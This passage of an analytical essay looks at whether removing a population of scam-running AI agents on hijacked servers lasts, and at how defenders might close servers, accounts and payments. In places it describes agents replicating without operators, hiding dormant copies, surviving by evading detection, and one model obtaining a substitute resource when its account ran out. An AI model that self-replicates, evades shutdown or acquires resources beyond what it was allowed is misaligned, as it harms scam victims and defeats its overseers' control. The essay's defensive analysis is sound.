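Suppose a few people run 1,000 agents that send scam messages. The agents use an AI company's model and run on servers they broke into through one security flaw. The table compares what happens if defenders only delete the agents with what happens if they also repair the servers, close the accounts and block the payments.

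| Who might return or take over | Agents deleted, nothing else changed | Servers, accounts and payments closed too |
|---|---|---|
| The people behind the agents | Relaunch from saved files, perhaps within days | Must find new servers, a new model and a new way to collect money |
| Other people's agents | Can use the freed servers and reach the same victims | Can continue if they use a different flaw, model and payment method |
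| Human scammers | Can reach the same victims | Can still reach the same victims |
| Lawful agents | Have no use for the gap | Have no use for the gap |

In criminal markets, gaps refilled fastest where operators were still at large, newcomers could start cheaply and customers could easily switch. If defenders only delete the agents, the operators remain at large and newcomers can still start cheaply. The operators need only their text files and new accounts to restart, and half of the seized booters came back quickly even though they had far more to rebuild. Other people with working agents could also expand by paying for more computing power.

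Distrust held back buyers on darknet markets, but it wouldn't slow down AI agents that run scams, because victims don't choose their scammer. Agents that sold services to criminals, such as writing phishing emails to order, would still have to win their customers' trust, which might take a newcomer months.

Fear of arrest could also have less effect when agents have no human operator, because such an agent can lose only its money and its running copies, and losing one copy matters little if it has 99 others. Human operators can still go to prison, which discourages them from expanding. A widely reported arrest might therefore scare off human competitors and leave more of the market to agents without operators.

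Other AI agents would fill the gap only if rivals knew how to run them profitably. Few people seem able to do that at present, judging by METR's tests, so other agents would probably take over only a small part of the trade. The original operators and human scammers would fill most of the gap. If capable agents were common, rivals could expand within hours, because launching a copy takes so little time.

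Suppose that the agents had been collecting $100,000 a month. Three months after the deletion, relaunched copies are collecting $30,000, and other agents and human scammers together are collecting $35,000 more than they would have otherwise. The displacement ratio is

$$\frac{35{,}000}{100{,}000-30{,}000}=0.5$$

The original operators have recovered 30% of the scam income and their rivals have taken another 35%, so 65% has returned. To measure this in practice, investigators would need to know who received each victim's money, because counting agents would miss the human scammers.

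### Closing the resource as well

Repairing the servers is the most useful of the additional measures, because it stops everyone from exploiting the repaired flaw, including criminals who have never used an AI model. Closing accounts with one AI company stops only the agents that depend on that company. Their operators could switch to another company or to an open-weight model, just as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 found a free substitute when its account ran out of credit. Blocking one cryptocurrency might achieve even less, because agents may be able to issue new currencies faster than anyone can shut them down.

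Even an incomplete closure can matter if the agents were only just able to grow. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, suppose defenders permanently raise the fraction of agents lost in each round, so that the success rate needed for growth rises from 20% to 25%. The critical size rises from about 463 agents to about 2,900. A population of 1,000, which had been growing, would now shrink without anyone having to find its members. A one-off deletion leaves the critical size unchanged, so a permanent change has an advantage whatever the particular numbers, although they determine how large the advantage is.

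The niche has to stay closed. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing a hostile AI system from eliminating it, and warns that relaxing containment too early brings back the original conditions, because the system may have left dormant copies on other devices. An agent consisting of 50 kilobytes of text could sit on almost any computer for years at no cost. Blocking payments for a month and then lifting the block would mostly delay the agents' return. Repairs last longer, because the owner of a repaired server has no reason to restore the flaw.

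Broad measures can also harm the wrong users. *What if Agent-4 breaks out* compares several fictional scenarios, and in one of them an internet lockdown shuts down the law-abiding companies and causes a recession, while most of the hostile networks keep running. The mechanism is plausible because lawful users obey rules that criminals ignore. Identity checks for renting a few GPUs would similarly burden researchers and small companies but not agents on hijacked machines. If lawful agents had been competing with unlawful ones for the same work, such rules could even leave more of it to the unlawful ones.

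Human scammers would be the least affected. They ran the same scams before there were capable agents, and they don't need the servers or the model. How much of the agents' income they took over would depend on whether the agents had been taking victims from them or finding new ones. If the agents had mostly reached people whom human scammers found too expensive to pursue, such as speakers of less common languages, much of the scam income would disappear with the agents.

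### Has the job come back, or the system?

Whether the human scammers' return makes the operation a failure depends on its purpose. If it was meant to protect scam victims, every dollar that human scammers take in the agents' place counts against it. If it was meant to stop one especially dangerous system, such as one that could adapt its attacks to almost any network, it would still be a success even if the scams returned in full, as long as less capable criminals were running them. To judge whether the system had been stopped, investigators would need to know whether copies of it still exist and whether anyone can run them, which the amount of scamming would not show.

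Scam income can also understate the danger. It could stay down for a year while a dangerous system lay dormant or moved to something less visible. Or it could return to its old level with more dangerous agents behind it, if the survivors were the ones best at hiding. Cadotte shows that a population's average rate of unauthorised copying can rise even though no individual agent changes, because the riskier variants leave more copies. Counting agents or stolen dollars would not reveal this.

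If a system runs on a company's private model, the company can prevent its return by keeping the model secure and refusing access. A system that runs on an open-weight model can return whenever somebody downloads the model, however thoroughly defenders have cleaned up. Leaked models pose a similar problem. In Ånestrand's scenario, sellers on the dark web offer access to a stolen model within a month of its deployment, so a government that deleted every running copy would have to do it again as soon as the next buyer launched one.

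It may be unclear what counts as the same system. *Persona self replication experiment* describes reproducing an AI persona, a consistent character that a model adopts, on Llama 3.3, an open-weight model very different from the original. The original persona had trouble telling the copy from itself. That is a weak test of whether the copy would behave the same way in a long task, and a dangerous skill might not survive the move to a weaker model. But it suggests that blocking one model doesn't necessarily end a family of agents defined by their instructions.

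After a removal, investigators could also easily mistake new agents for the old population coming back. A revived Sality would have been easy to attribute because of its operator's cryptographic key. AI agents don't need such a key, and two unrelated people who launch the same open-weight model with similar instructions will get agents that write alike and probably try the same tricks.
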